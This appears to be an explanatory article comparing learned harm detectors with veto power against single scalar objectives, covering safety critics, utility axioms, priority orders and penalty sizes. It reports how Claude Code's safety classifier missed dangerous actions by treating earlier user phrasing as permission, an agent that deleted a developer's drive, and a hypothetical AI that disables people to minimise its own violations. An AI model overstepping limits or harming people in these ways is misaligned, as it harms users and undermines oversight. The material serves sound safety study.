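# Learned harm detectors with veto power compared with a single scalar objective

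## What does it mean to give learned harm detectors a veto?

An artificial agent is a computer program that observes its surroundings, takes an action, and observes the result. Designers who want an agent to do a job without causing damage have two broad options. They can combine everything they care about into a single number, called a scalar objective, and build the agent to maximise it. Or they can let the agent pursue the job and add separate harm detectors, each of which has learned to recognise one kind of harm and can block or discount the agent's actions. A detector has a veto if it can rule out an action entirely, however useful the action would be.

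### The agent and its objective

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which studies how a program, called the agent, can learn from the consequences of its actions. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment, and the action is what the agent does in that state. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) writes these as s, a, r and π.

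Reward measures only the immediate result, whereas a value function gives the value of a state, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines as how much reward the agent can expect to accumulate from that state onwards. Later rewards usually count for a little less, through a discount factor γ just below 1, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. For example, deleting a folder may earn a reward today because it frees space, but still have a low value because the agent must rebuild the folder tomorrow. An agent with a scalar objective compares actions by one such expected total, so anything its designers want it to avoid has to appear in the sum.

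A design with harm detectors keeps an action's task value separate from its harm scores. Task value is how good the action is for the job alone, before any detector scores it.

### What a harm detector learns from

A harm detector is a learned function that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a score for one kind of harm, for instance between 0 (no sign of harm) and 1 (near certainty). Unlike a hand-written rule, such as a list of folders that no program may touch, it generalises from examples to cases nobody listed. It can therefore produce false alarms, where it fires on a harmless action, and misses, where it fails to fire on a harmful one.

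The most direct way to train a harm detector is on human judgement. People label actions as harmful or harmless, and the detector learns to reproduce the labels. One deployed system that draws on such labels is the classifier guarding Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent. It is a language model that works from written instructions, with more than twenty rules on what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage and sending internal data outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that its engineers tuned the classifier's first stage against 52 real actions that an employee had refused or that were later flagged.

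Where harm is easy to register, as with a robot's collision, observed outcomes can replace the labels. *Recovery RL* (2020) trains a detector of this sort, which the field calls a safety critic, on the rule

Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if the present state violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and E denotes an expected value. If a violation has already happened the score is 1. If not, the score is the expected score one step later, shrunk slightly by γ. Repeated over many recorded steps, this carries the collision's score back to the actions that led up to it. *MESA* (2021) fits the same quantity to a collected dataset by minimising squared error. There is one complication, which *Safety Modulation* (2025) sets out: the agent maximises reward but does not maximise cost, so the prediction has to follow the actions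 that the current policy would take. A score learned in this way belongs to a particular policy and can go stale when the policy changes.

A detector that looks only at immediate results will miss harm that an action makes unavoidable later. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, built a small simulated world in which an agent has to bring people water before a deadline, and the water is sometimes poisoned. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, delaying harms nobody immediately, so it scores 1, the best possible grade, on a measure of immediate consequences. But one step later, only harmful options remain. On a measure that includes future consequences, the same delay scores 0.2, and only swapping the water passes.

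A detector can also predict harm from explicit hypotheses about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) considers estimating, while the agent runs, an upper bound on the probability that it will violate a given safety specification. If several theories fit the evidence, the detector can use the highest probability of harm that any of them implies. The real risk is no higher than this estimate, provided the true theory is among them.

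### Five ways to combine detectors with task value

Suppose an agent must free disk space. This routine job can cause harm. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* reports that a developer told a programming agent to clear a project's cache and lost the contents of an entire drive. In this example, the agent can choose among four actions, and three detectors score each action for data loss, privacy and disruption. The numbers are invented.

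| Action | Task value | Data loss | Privacy | Disruption | Value after penalties of weight 5 | Value after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old backups | 10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.25 | 3.42 |
| B: delete temporary files | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.00 | 4.87 |
| C: move logs to an outside service | 8 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 3.75 | 2.05 |
| D: ask the owner | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.80 | 1.92 |

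If the agent considered only task value, it would delete the backups. Once the detectors are added, its choice depends on the rule for combining them.

A weighted penalty subtracts each score, multiplied by a weight, from the task value. With every weight at 5, A's scores add up to 0.75, so its penalty is 3.75. That leaves A with 6.25, compared with 5.00 for B, so the agent still deletes the backups, although the data-loss detector scored that action at 0.60.

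A multiplicative gate multiplies the task value by a factor between 0 and 1. If each detector contributes the factor (1 − score), A scores 10 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 3.42 and B scores 4.87, so the agent deletes the temporary files. *SCPO* (2023) uses this kind of gate in training, multiplying the reward by a learned safety factor that is 0 for an action certain to break a constraint and 1 for a safe one. The gate works only for task values above zero. Multiplying a task value of −4 by 0.40 raises it to −1.6, so the harmful action scores better than it would without the gate.

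A threshold veto removes every action that any detector scores above a threshold, however high the action's task value. The agent then takes the action with the highest task value from those that remain, called the permitted set. At a threshold of 0.5, A is removed for data loss and C for privacy, so the agent chooses B, which has a higher task value than D. Balogh's simulated agent follows the same procedure, except that its detector measures acceptability instead of harm, and an action must score at least ½ for every person it affects.

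Under a strict priority order, or lexicographic order, the agent compares actions on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) illustrates this with a small planning problem in which the agent forgoes a high reward for a safer route, and pursues the larger reward only from a position where both routes are equally safe. In the disk example, if avoiding data loss has priority, the agent asks the owner, because that action has the lowest data-loss score, 0.01. Compared with B, this improves the data-loss score by 0.04 and gives up 4 units of task value. Learned scores almost never tie exactly, so under a strict order task value may never affect the choice. Some versions therefore allow slack. If the agent treats data-loss scores within 0.05 of the best as equal and compares task value next, it deletes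 the temporary files.

The remaining rule limits the average. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected total of each harm score below a limit, usually through an adjustable multiplier that sets the penalty per unit of harm. This still allows individual bad actions. Suppose the agent frees space every week by choosing between A and B, and must keep its average data-loss score at or below 0.16. It can delete temporary files (A) four weeks in five and some old backups (B) in the fifth, since 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16. This schedule meets the limit and raises the agent's average task value from 6 to 6.8.

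### When the veto leaves nothing

The threshold veto gives the same answer, B, for any threshold from 0.10 up to just short of 0.60. Outside that range, the result changes abruptly. At 0.04 the veto also removes B, because its data-loss and privacy scores are both 0.05, so the agent can only ask the owner. At 0.005 the veto rules out asking too, and the permitted set is empty.

The designer then needs a fallback action for when the detectors veto everything. Doing nothing can itself cause harm. A full disk can bring down the services that write to it, and in Balogh's world an unanswered request for water counts as a harm. Balogh's agent instead takes the least bad option, choosing from the actions with the highest acceptability. In the disk example, if each action is judged by its worst score, that would be D at 0.02. *Recovery RL* hands control to a separate recovery policy when the risk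 score is too high. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user to approve each action, as Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. Components that stop or replace unsafe actions like this are called shields.

### Veto weight

The five rules can be compared by their veto weight, which is how much task value it takes to get an action past a detector. A and B are convenient for measuring it because they have identical privacy and disruption scores, so any difference in treatment comes from the data-loss detector.

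With penalties of weight 5, data loss lowers A's score by 3.00 and B's by 0.25. A needs 2.75 more task value than B to win, and it does win because it has 4 more. Under the gate, A's task value would have to exceed 14.25, which is 8.25 more than B's. Under the veto at 0.5 or the strict priority order, no amount of task value is enough, so the veto weight is infinite. A limit on the average has no veto weight fixed in advance, since the penalty per unit of harm depends on how tight the limit is.

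A veto gives complete protection against harms that the detector recognises but none against those it scores slightly too low, because the veto's infinite weight applies only past the threshold. Suppose the data-loss detector gives A a score of 0.45 when it should have given 0.60. A veto at 0.5 then lets A through at its full task value of 10, and the agent deletes the backups. With the same wrong score, the gate reduces A's value to 4.70, and the agent still chooses B.

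### Why anyone wants this design, and why anyone doubts it

A veto is appealing largely because harms come in different kinds. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car, which has to weigh travel time and energy against harm to its occupants, other people, animals and property. The engineers who build it are mostly not ethicists or lawyers, and there are no agreed weights for these objectives, but a weighted sum forces them to choose some. *LPPG-RL* (2025) argues that engineers who know only that safety comes first end up assigning extreme weights by hand and searching among the results, with no guarantee that the higher priority holds. The experiments in *LexiSafe* (2026) partly support this. Raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce violations, but training on the objectives in order of priority satisfied the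 most important one.

A veto can also protect against errors in a single measure. An agent that maximises one number tends to find actions whose number is too high, including those scored too high by mistake. If A's task value were accidentally entered as 100, A would be chosen under both the penalty and the gate, but the veto at 0.5 would still remove it. With separate detectors, one can also catch harm that another misses, as long as they do not all fail on the same cases.

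Finally, a list of scores helps people understand the agent's choices. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a single-objective system can report little more than the state it perceived and that its action maximised reward. With separate scores, an overseer can see that the agent rejected A for a data-loss score of 0.60, ask what it would have done under a different threshold, and change the threshold without retraining the detectors. Combining the scores with penalties or gates does produce a more complicated single objective, but people can still inspect and adjust its parts. It is harder to say whether a scalar can represent a veto.

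The first doubt about giving a detector a veto is that it will block harmless actions. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the fast first stage of the Claude Code classifier blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and on the 52 dangerous ones it missed 6.6%. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is a rough figure because it rests on only 52 cases, but the direction of the change is clear enough. Whether such a detector is worth having depends on what it replaces. In a later study by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts and caught it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

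Each detector also needs its own training data, adds computation to every action it checks, and can break or go out of date independently. Someone has to design the fallback as well.

Detectors with vetoes still weigh harms against each other, but less visibly. Setting all three thresholds at 0.5 applies the same bar to a permanent loss of data and a brief interruption of service. If the data-loss detector returned scores half as large, A would score 0.30 and pass, though nobody had decided that backups matter less. A detector can also weigh considerations internally. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but then accepted something the user said earlier, such as "clean up the PR", as permission. In effect, it weighed apparent consent against harm in a way that no engineer had specified. Anthropic has since added a category of "hard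 denies" that the classifier should never approve, which covers sending code or secrets to outside services. A user who wants such an action has to switch the mode off or run the command personally.

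## Can a single scalar objective express a veto?

For one decision with known scores, a single number per action can reproduce a veto. In the disk example, a veto at 0.5 removes A (deleting old backups) and C (moving logs to an outside service), then ranks B (deleting temporary files) above D (asking the owner). A designer gets the same choice by giving A and C a value of −100 and leaving B at 6 and D at 2. This works for any finite list of options that the agent can rank from best to worst. It is harder when the agent must choose between chances of harm, because the numbers must then also rank every gamble correctly. The theory of when such numbers exist comes from economics.

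### The four axioms of expected utility

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about choices between lotteries. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 99% chance of a clean disk and a 1% chance of a lost drive. The theorem assumes four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences.

Completeness requires the agent to rank any two lotteries, though it may rank them equal. Transitivity requires that if it prefers lottery A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option leaves the preference between them unchanged. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one with the same odds that gives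 a banana on heads instead. Continuity requires that some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one. If the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between them must be exactly as good as the banana.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if one can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature.

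Continuity is the axiom that conflicts with an absolute veto. Suppose a thorough clean-up has a utility of 10, a modest one 6, and a lost drive −1,000. Let q be the chance that attempting the thorough clean-up loses the drive. The agent is indifferent between that gamble and a certain modest clean-up when 10(1 − q) − 1,000q = 6, which makes q about 0.4%. If the lost drive has a utility of −1,000,000, q falls to about four in a million. For any finite utility, q stays above zero, so the agent will accept a small enough risk of losing the drive. In practice, a large penalty can still match a veto when task values are bounded and the risks that matter are not too small.

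### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. *Reward is Enough* (2021), by Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, goes beyond which goals a reward can express and argues that maximising reward is enough to account for intelligence and its associated abilities.

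Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the first claim holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of the agent's observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The four axioms already give each complete history a utility. However, that utility might depend on everything in the history, whereas a reward has to be computable at each step from the latest observation and action.

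They therefore add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Roughly, placing the same step t in front of two different histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1. If and only if preferences satisfy all five axioms, the utility of a history h with t placed in front of it splits up as

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

which is the reward for the first step plus the discounted utility of the rest.

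This fifth axiom rules out some vetoes that don't involve infinite badness. Suppose a backup exists in two copies, and the agent may delete either copy but not both. Deleting the second copy is better than keeping it while the first exists, but much worse once the first is gone. Putting "delete the first copy" in front of both histories therefore reverses the preference between them. Multiplying their difference in value by a number between 0 and 1 cannot produce that reversal. Bowling and colleagues trace a similar puzzle to the same axiom. In it, the agent must act differently in two states but may choose which action to take in which state. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state. If the agent observes whether the first copy still exists, deleting the last copy becomes a different step with its own reward.

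The theorem turns the reward hypothesis into a test that a particular goal can pass or fail, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis itself. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write that anyone who uses a reward function of this kind forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. The completeness axiom, for example, excludes any goal that treats two values, such as happiness and justice, as incomparable. Abel et al. recommend that the field keep using rewards but stay open to other ways of expressing goals.

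### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Silver and his co-authors recognized that agents have several objectives. They held that a scalar reward can represent a weighted combination of them, and that methods built for several objectives solve special cases. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar reward is the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry. An agent that can handle a list can therefore handle a scalar, but the reverse is not true.

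Their more technical point is that a veto can select some options that a weighted sum cannot. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent can also compress the old backups, option E. E has a task value of 7.5 and a data-loss score of 0.30, and its privacy and disruption scores match those of A and B. Let w be the penalty weight on data loss. E beats A only if w is above 8.33, because A has 2.5 more task value and 0.30 more data loss. E beats B only if w is below 6. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a weighted penalty never selects E. A data-loss veto at 0.4 selects E because it removes A and C, leaving E with the highest task value.

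On a graph of task value against data loss, E lies below the straight line from B to A. Vamplew and colleagues say such options lie in a concave region of the Pareto front, the set of options that no alternative beats on every objective.

The example is evidence against adding up weighted scores, but not against scalar objectives in general. If the agent subtracts 12 times the square of each score instead, it picks E. Missing E also isn't a loss for someone who cares only about averages. An agent that picks A 45% of the time and B the other 55% gets an average task value of 7.8 and an average data-loss score just under 0.30, both better than E's. E matters to someone who objects to any single action with a score of 0.60.

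A strict priority order is a harder case, because no formula can express it when harm and task value vary continuously. Suppose each can take any value between 0 and 1, and suppose a function u ranks every combination by harm first and task value second. At each level of harm, u must be higher for the best task value than for the worst, so these two values of u bound an interval. Intervals for different levels of harm cannot overlap, and each contains at least one rational number. But there are uncountably many levels of harm and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist. The proof does not apply to a computer, which stores harm and task value to finite precision, though the numbers it would need may be enormous.

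Vamplew and colleagues also consider the defence that an agent trained on a single reward might develop separate objectives internally. Evolution selects for reproduction alone, yet it produced animals with separate drives for food, water and the avoidance of pain. They accept that this could happen, but the agent would have to restructure itself, and they think it more practical to build the objectives in. They add that learning about each reward separately lets an agent prepare for later changes in priorities, because it can reweigh the individual rewards, which it could not do if it had seen only their total.

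### Giving up continuity

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, every outcome still has a utility, though it may be a list of numbers instead of one. The agent compares the expected values of these lists in priority order, using later entries only to break ties in earlier ones. Economists already knew that a single number cannot represent such a priority order. Shakerinava and colleagues stress that Hausner also showed that any preference which satisfies the other three axioms but cannot be represented by a single number must be a priority order.

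Adding any multiple of a higher-priority entry in the list to a lower-priority one leaves the agent's choices unchanged. For example, adding ten times the safety entry to task value makes no difference, because the agent compares task values only between options whose safety entries are equal. But adding even a little task value to the safety entry would change its choices.

Hausner's theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava and colleagues supply a condition, which they call Safety First, under which two entries are enough. It assumes one outcome, written o†, that is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. In symbols, for all safe lotteries p and q and every ε > 0,

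εo† + (1 − ε)p ≺ q,

where ≺ means "is worse than".

Let p be a thorough clean-up, q a modest one and o† the loss of the drive. Continuity requires some probability α at which the gamble "p with probability α, otherwise o†" is as good as q. The gamble is better than q when α is 1, because it is then simply p, but it is worse than q at any lower α, even 0.999999, because it then risks losing the drive. No value of α makes the agent indifferent, so continuity fails.

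If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, each safe outcome gets 0 in the first entry and its ordinary utility in the second, and o† gets (−1, 0). The expected first entry is then minus the probability of disaster, so the agent minimises that probability and compares options by usefulness only when they are equally risky. Over a sequence of steps, each step's reward counts in proportion to the chance that the rest of the run stays safe.

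However, this construction records only whether a disaster happens, so it ranks all outcomes in the disaster class equally. If the class includes both losing one customer's archive and losing every customer's archive, the agent is indifferent between them. Ranking disasters by severity requires additional entries.

### Limits on risk give up independence too

Safety First tolerates no avoidable risk. A limit on average cost does tolerate some, and it gives up more of the theory in return.

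Suppose an agent must keep its expected data-loss score at or below 0.16. It has to prefer B to A, because A's score is 0.60. Now suppose the agent carries out its chosen action with probability one quarter and otherwise asks the owner, which has a score of 0.01. The version with A has an expected data-loss score of 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.1575, which is within the limit, and an expected task value of 4. The version with B has an expected task value of 3, so the agent now prefers the version with A. Independence forbids this reversal, because the only change was to mix both options with the same third one. Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of the same kind from two actions and four possible histories. They also show that a limit of this kind breaks continuity, because a mixture can go from forbidden to permitted without passing through a point of indifference.

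A threshold veto has the same defect if its detector scores whole plans. If the detector instead scores each action just before the agent takes it, the draw has already happened, so the detector blocks A whatever the odds were. The agent can then start the day by choosing a plan that its own veto stops halfway through.

These violations affect what the best policy looks like. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a finite number of states and actions, some policy that never randomises is best from every starting point. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the same is true under a priority order, given discounting. Under a cost limit, the best policy may have to randomise, as in the weekly schedule that alternated between A and B. It may also depend on where the agent began. Suppose the limit on total data loss is 0.65. An agent that took an unavoidable risk of 0.10 on its way to the disk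 would exceed the limit by choosing A there every time, while an agent that arrived without risk would not, even though both have the same options at the disk. The paper attributes this difference between a priority order and a cost limit to independence, which a priority order keeps.

A strict priority is not necessarily the better goal. Shakerinava and colleagues compare the methods on a task where an agent must reach a target past an unsafe region. The agent cuts through part of the region to arrive sooner if it has a penalty or a limit above zero, but goes around it under a strict priority or a limit of zero. The better route depends on how bad the region is. The researchers consider strict priority appropriate only for objectives that cannot be traded off, and they acknowledge that such cases may be less common in practice.

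### A committee whose members hold vetoes

A veto design can also give up completeness. In one such design, the agent makes a change only if no harm detector rejects it and a separate component representing the task doesn't reject it either. When they disagree, the agent leaves things as they are.

*Why Not Subagents?*, an essay by John Wentworth and David Lorell, illustrates such a committee with two people who have to share a pizza. They hold one pizza at a time and receive offers to swap it for another, and either person can veto a swap. Their utilities are as follows.

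| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

If they have mushroom, John vetoes a swap to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a swap to mushroom or pepperoni. The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two, although both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom. No utility function fits this pattern, because treating "no preference" as equal utility would make mushroom and pepperoni both equal to anchovy, and therefore to each other, which contradicts their shared preference for pepperoni.

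Wentworth had argued some years earlier that a committee of this kind is efficient, and that it is a natural model for any system that has incomplete preferences but can't be exploited. *Why Not Subagents?* withdraws the first claim, because John and David can do better by signing a contract before any offers arrive. John agrees not to veto swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David agrees not to veto swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, the two swaps turn a mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one, which suits them both.

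The bargain is fair only if the two kinds of swap happen equally often, so each concession applies with a probability chosen to balance them. Suppose the contract changes the outcome from mushroom to anchovy in 10% of cases and from anchovy to pepperoni in another 10%. The share of anchovy is unchanged, and each person's expected utility rises by 0.1.

John Wentworth generalises this to any committee that prefers one state to another but has no preference between either of them and some third state. A randomised contract of this sort can make every member of such a committee better off. Once no such set of three states remains, a utility function describes the committee. So unless bargaining fails, a committee whose members hold vetoes has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser. In the disk example, the data-loss detector would stop vetoing one risky deletion if the agent gave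 up a worse one elsewhere.

The result can apply even to ordinary classifiers, which do not negotiate, because the essay points out that a designer or a training process could complete the preferences from outside. If engineers tune all the detectors together for the best overall outcome, they can bring about the same exchange without any detector agreeing to it.

The essay acknowledges that its argument is informal. It assumes that members share the same beliefs about which offers will come, and that they ignore future offers when they vote but consider them when they sign the contract. The second assumption is the most disputed. Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AI systems easier to shut down. He reasoned that an agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer run has little reason to resist. Defenders of that approach reply that short-sighted voting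 causes the waste, not incomplete preferences.

The pizza example supports them when the offers are known in advance. Suppose John and David have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. If they vote on one swap at a time, they refuse the first and keep the mushroom. If they instead compare whole plans and discard any whose result both like less than another available result, they rule out keeping the mushroom because both prefer pepperoni. They accept the first swap and may then stop at anchovy or continue to pepperoni. Neither choice wastes anything, and they still have no preference between anchovy and pepperoni.

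The dispute is harder to settle when offers are uncertain. If the committee can randomise between plans, any plan that cannot be improved for everyone also maximises some weighted sum of the members' utilities. An observer who saw the committee carry out such a plan could mistake it for a single maximiser. But the committee would have accepted several plans, each implying different weights, and its preferences did not determine which one it carried out. Wentworth and Lorell's argument therefore shows that exercising vetoes one step at a time can be wasteful, but not that avoiding the waste requires a complete set of exchange rates.

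### Does strict priority paralyse the agent?

The most serious practical objection to strict priority is that any increase in the probability of harm, however small, outweighs any benefit. Suppose one option finishes the job with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and another achieves nothing with a chance of 0.9 in a million. Under Safety First, the agent chooses the second option, even if the job is to cure a disease. Learned detectors make this problem worse because their errors are much larger than the one-in-ten-million difference between these options. When several options are about equally safe, the choice therefore depends on noise in the detector.

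D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, examines the corresponding problem in moral philosophy. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do. If designers forbid an AI system any act with a nonzero probability of serious harm, they forbid virtually every act. A priority order avoids this because it always permits the option with the lowest risk, but that option may be useless.

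Whether doing nothing is safest depends largely on how the detector treats harm that the agent merely allows. D'Alessandro discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that even a short drive slightly changes when other people conceive children, and therefore who is born. The drive thus helps to cause everything those people later suffer. If causing harm is given a much larger, though still finite, weight than providing benefits or allowing harm, the best course is to do as little as possible.

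A detector that also scores the harm from inaction removes the bias towards doing nothing, but it can bias the agent towards intervening. An agent whose first priority is to minimise the probability of harm has a reason to intervene wherever that lowers the probability. In one of D'Alessandro's scenarios, an AI system expects people to use it for acts it considers wrong, so it disables those people first to minimise its own future violations. The scenario is extreme, and it depends on reading the rule as an instruction to minimise violations over time. Using a harm detector only to block proposed actions, rather than as the agent's first goal, avoids this incentive because the agent gains nothing by preventing a violation that has not come up.

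The obvious remedy for paralysis is to ignore any risk below a threshold. D'Alessandro objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary, and that it gives no guidance when every option exceeds it, even if one would cause a thousand deaths and another human extinction. A fallback that ranks forbidden actions by severity answers the second objection. Risks below the threshold can also accumulate. If the threshold is 2% and an agent takes a hundred separate actions with a 1% risk each, every action passes, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%.

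Slack, which treats nearly equal harm scores as tied, can make preferences intransitive. Suppose three options have data-loss scores of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.09 and task values of 2, 6 and 8, and scores within 0.05 of each other count as equal. In pairwise comparisons, the third option beats the second and the second beats the first, both on task value, but the first beats the third on safety. Measuring slack from the safest available option avoids this cycle, but the choice then depends on which other options are available. With all three available, the agent picks the second. Removing the first option, which the agent would not have picked, makes it switch to the third.

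Paralysis is therefore a strong objection to strict priority rules applied to learned probabilities, but a much weaker one to rules that use thresholds or slack. Thresholds and slack make the system's preferences less orderly, which may be acceptable if the system has to get something done.

### Is a function of several values still one objective?

A sceptic can reply to the arguments so far for separate values that an agent using them is still an ordinary agent with a single, rather complicated objective. If V is the list containing an action's task value and its harm scores, and S is the rule that combines the list into one number, the agent picks the action with the highest S(V). Even a threshold veto fits this description, if S returns the task value when every harm score is below the threshold and minus infinity otherwise.

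The sceptic is right about any one decision, but keeping the values separate is still useful in practice because people can inspect V and can change S while the agent is running.

It also matters when the values are combined, even if the formula and the events the detector learns from stay the same. Suppose S subtracts a multiple of the square of the harm. One plan causes a harm of 0.4 for certain, and another has an even chance of causing 0.8 or nothing. If the designer builds the square into the reward, the agent squares each outcome before averaging, which gives 0.16 for the first plan and 0.32 for the second, so it avoids the gamble. If the agent combines the values only when it selects an action, the detector has already averaged the outcomes. Both plans then have an expected harm of 0.4, which squares to 0.16, so the agent is indifferent between them.

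The second kind of agent maximises a number at every step, but there may be no reward whose expected total it maximises over time. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can express. Five of them, including nonlinear functions of rewards and a logic for conditions such as "always" and "eventually", can each express a task that the other four cannot. None of the 17 both expresses everything the others can and is straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They also note that many methods for learning rewards from people assume that the reward depends only on the latest step. A designer who trains a detector with such a method may adopt that restriction without noticing.

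Changing S on a running agent alters its policy, so learned scores for long-run harm can become inaccurate, although those for immediate harm remain usable.

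## How large must a penalty be to work like a veto?

The size of the penalty needed to match a veto depends on how much the agent could gain by incurring it. Balogh's simulated world is useful for working this out because the agent has its own task, which competes with its job of helping people.

### An agent with a task of its own

In Balogh's world, a request for water arrives with probability one half at each step, and the agent has two steps to serve it. Bringing clean water to the right person earns a reward of 3. The agent can instead use a step on its own task for a reward r, which Balogh raises as high as 60 in some trials. It can also replace poisoned water, or do a faster version of its task that earns one unit more but uses up the time left for the request.

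The training target for the agent's acceptability scores comes from a model of the world. For each action, the calculation assumes the worst possible next state and the best later choices, and finds the lowest level of harm the agent can still guarantee not to exceed. Acceptability is 1 minus this level. A missed deadline has a harm level of 0.8 and so an acceptability of 0.2, while poisoning has a harm level of 1 and an acceptability of 0.

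The agent uses the lowest score among the people affected, so an action that scores 1 for one person and 0.2 for another fails the threshold of 0.5. Averaging would give it 0.6 and let it pass, so a benefit to one person could offset harm to another.

### Unbounded task values

Suppose an agent has one step left to serve a request. Serving it earns 3, and working on the agent's own task earns r minus a penalty c for missing the deadline. Considering this choice alone, the agent neglects the request when r exceeds 3 + c. Balogh checked penalties of 1, 10 and 1,000 and found thresholds of 4, 13 and 1,003. The threshold rises by the same amount as the penalty, so for any finite penalty, a large enough r leads the agent to neglect the request.

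Balogh's Proposition 1 extends this to any rule that adjusts task values before the agent picks the action with the highest value. A penalty changes the value t of a forbidden action to t − c, a gate changes it to gt, and a veto changes it to −∞. All three leave the values of permitted actions unchanged. The proposition identifies which rules ensure that the agent picks a permitted action, whatever the task values are.

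Under such a rule, every score that a forbidden action can receive after the adjustment must be lower than every score that the best permitted action can receive. If the two ranges touch or overlap, some combination of task values makes a forbidden action win or tie, and Balogh counts a tie as a failure.

A fixed penalty c fails this test because t − c grows without limit as t grows. Any gate g above zero also fails, because gt grows without limit too. Capping the forbidden values doesn't help either. If a rule gave every forbidden action a value of −1,000,000 and every permitted action were worth −1,000,001, the agent would still choose a forbidden one. Among rules that leave permitted values unchanged, only the veto, which gives forbidden actions a value of −∞, works in every case.

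A rule that also changes the values of permitted actions does not need an infinite penalty. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) compresses any number into the range between 0 and 1. If t is an action's original value, and forbidden actions receive σ(t) while permitted ones receive 1 + σ(t), every permitted action ranks above every forbidden one, and the permitted actions keep their order. This is consistent with the earlier proof that no formula can express a strict priority over continuously varying harm, because here there are only two levels, permitted and forbidden, and the number line has room for an interval for each.

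Compression has two practical drawbacks. In double-precision arithmetic, σ(40) and σ(50) both round to 1, so the agent can't tell a permitted action worth 40 from one worth 50. Compression also rules out forbidden actions only if the agent always takes the highest-valued action. Many learning agents instead sample actions with probability proportional to e raised to the action's value. If a permitted and a forbidden action both have a task value of 0, the permitted one receives 1.5 and the forbidden one 0.5, and such an agent choosing between them takes the forbidden one 27% of the time, compared with never under a veto.

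### Bounded task values

If every task value lies between −M and M, the worst case is a forbidden action worth M and permitted actions all worth −M. A penalty c is therefore guaranteed to work like a veto if and only if c is greater than 2M. At c = 2M, the forbidden action can tie with a permitted one. With task values between −10 and 10, for instance, any penalty above 20 gives the same choices as the veto, including the choice among permitted actions.

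This penalty applies only to forbidden actions and is the same size for each. The weighted penalties in the disk example instead rise in proportion to each detector's score and also apply to harmless actions. The difference shows when we raise the task value of A (deleting old backups) and leave the other three actions unchanged.

| Rule | Agent's choice while A loses | A wins once its task value exceeds |
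|---|---|---|
| Penalties of weight 5 | B: delete temporary files | 8.75 |
| Penalties of weight 10 | B: delete temporary files | 11.5 |
| Penalties of weight 100 | D: ask the owner | 73 |
| Multiplicative gate | B: delete temporary files | 14.25 |
| Flat charge of 20 for any score above 0.5 | B: delete temporary files | 26 |
| Veto at 0.5 | B: delete temporary files | never |

With weight 10, A's three scores cost it 7.5 and B's cost it 2. B is then worth 4, so A wins above 11.5.

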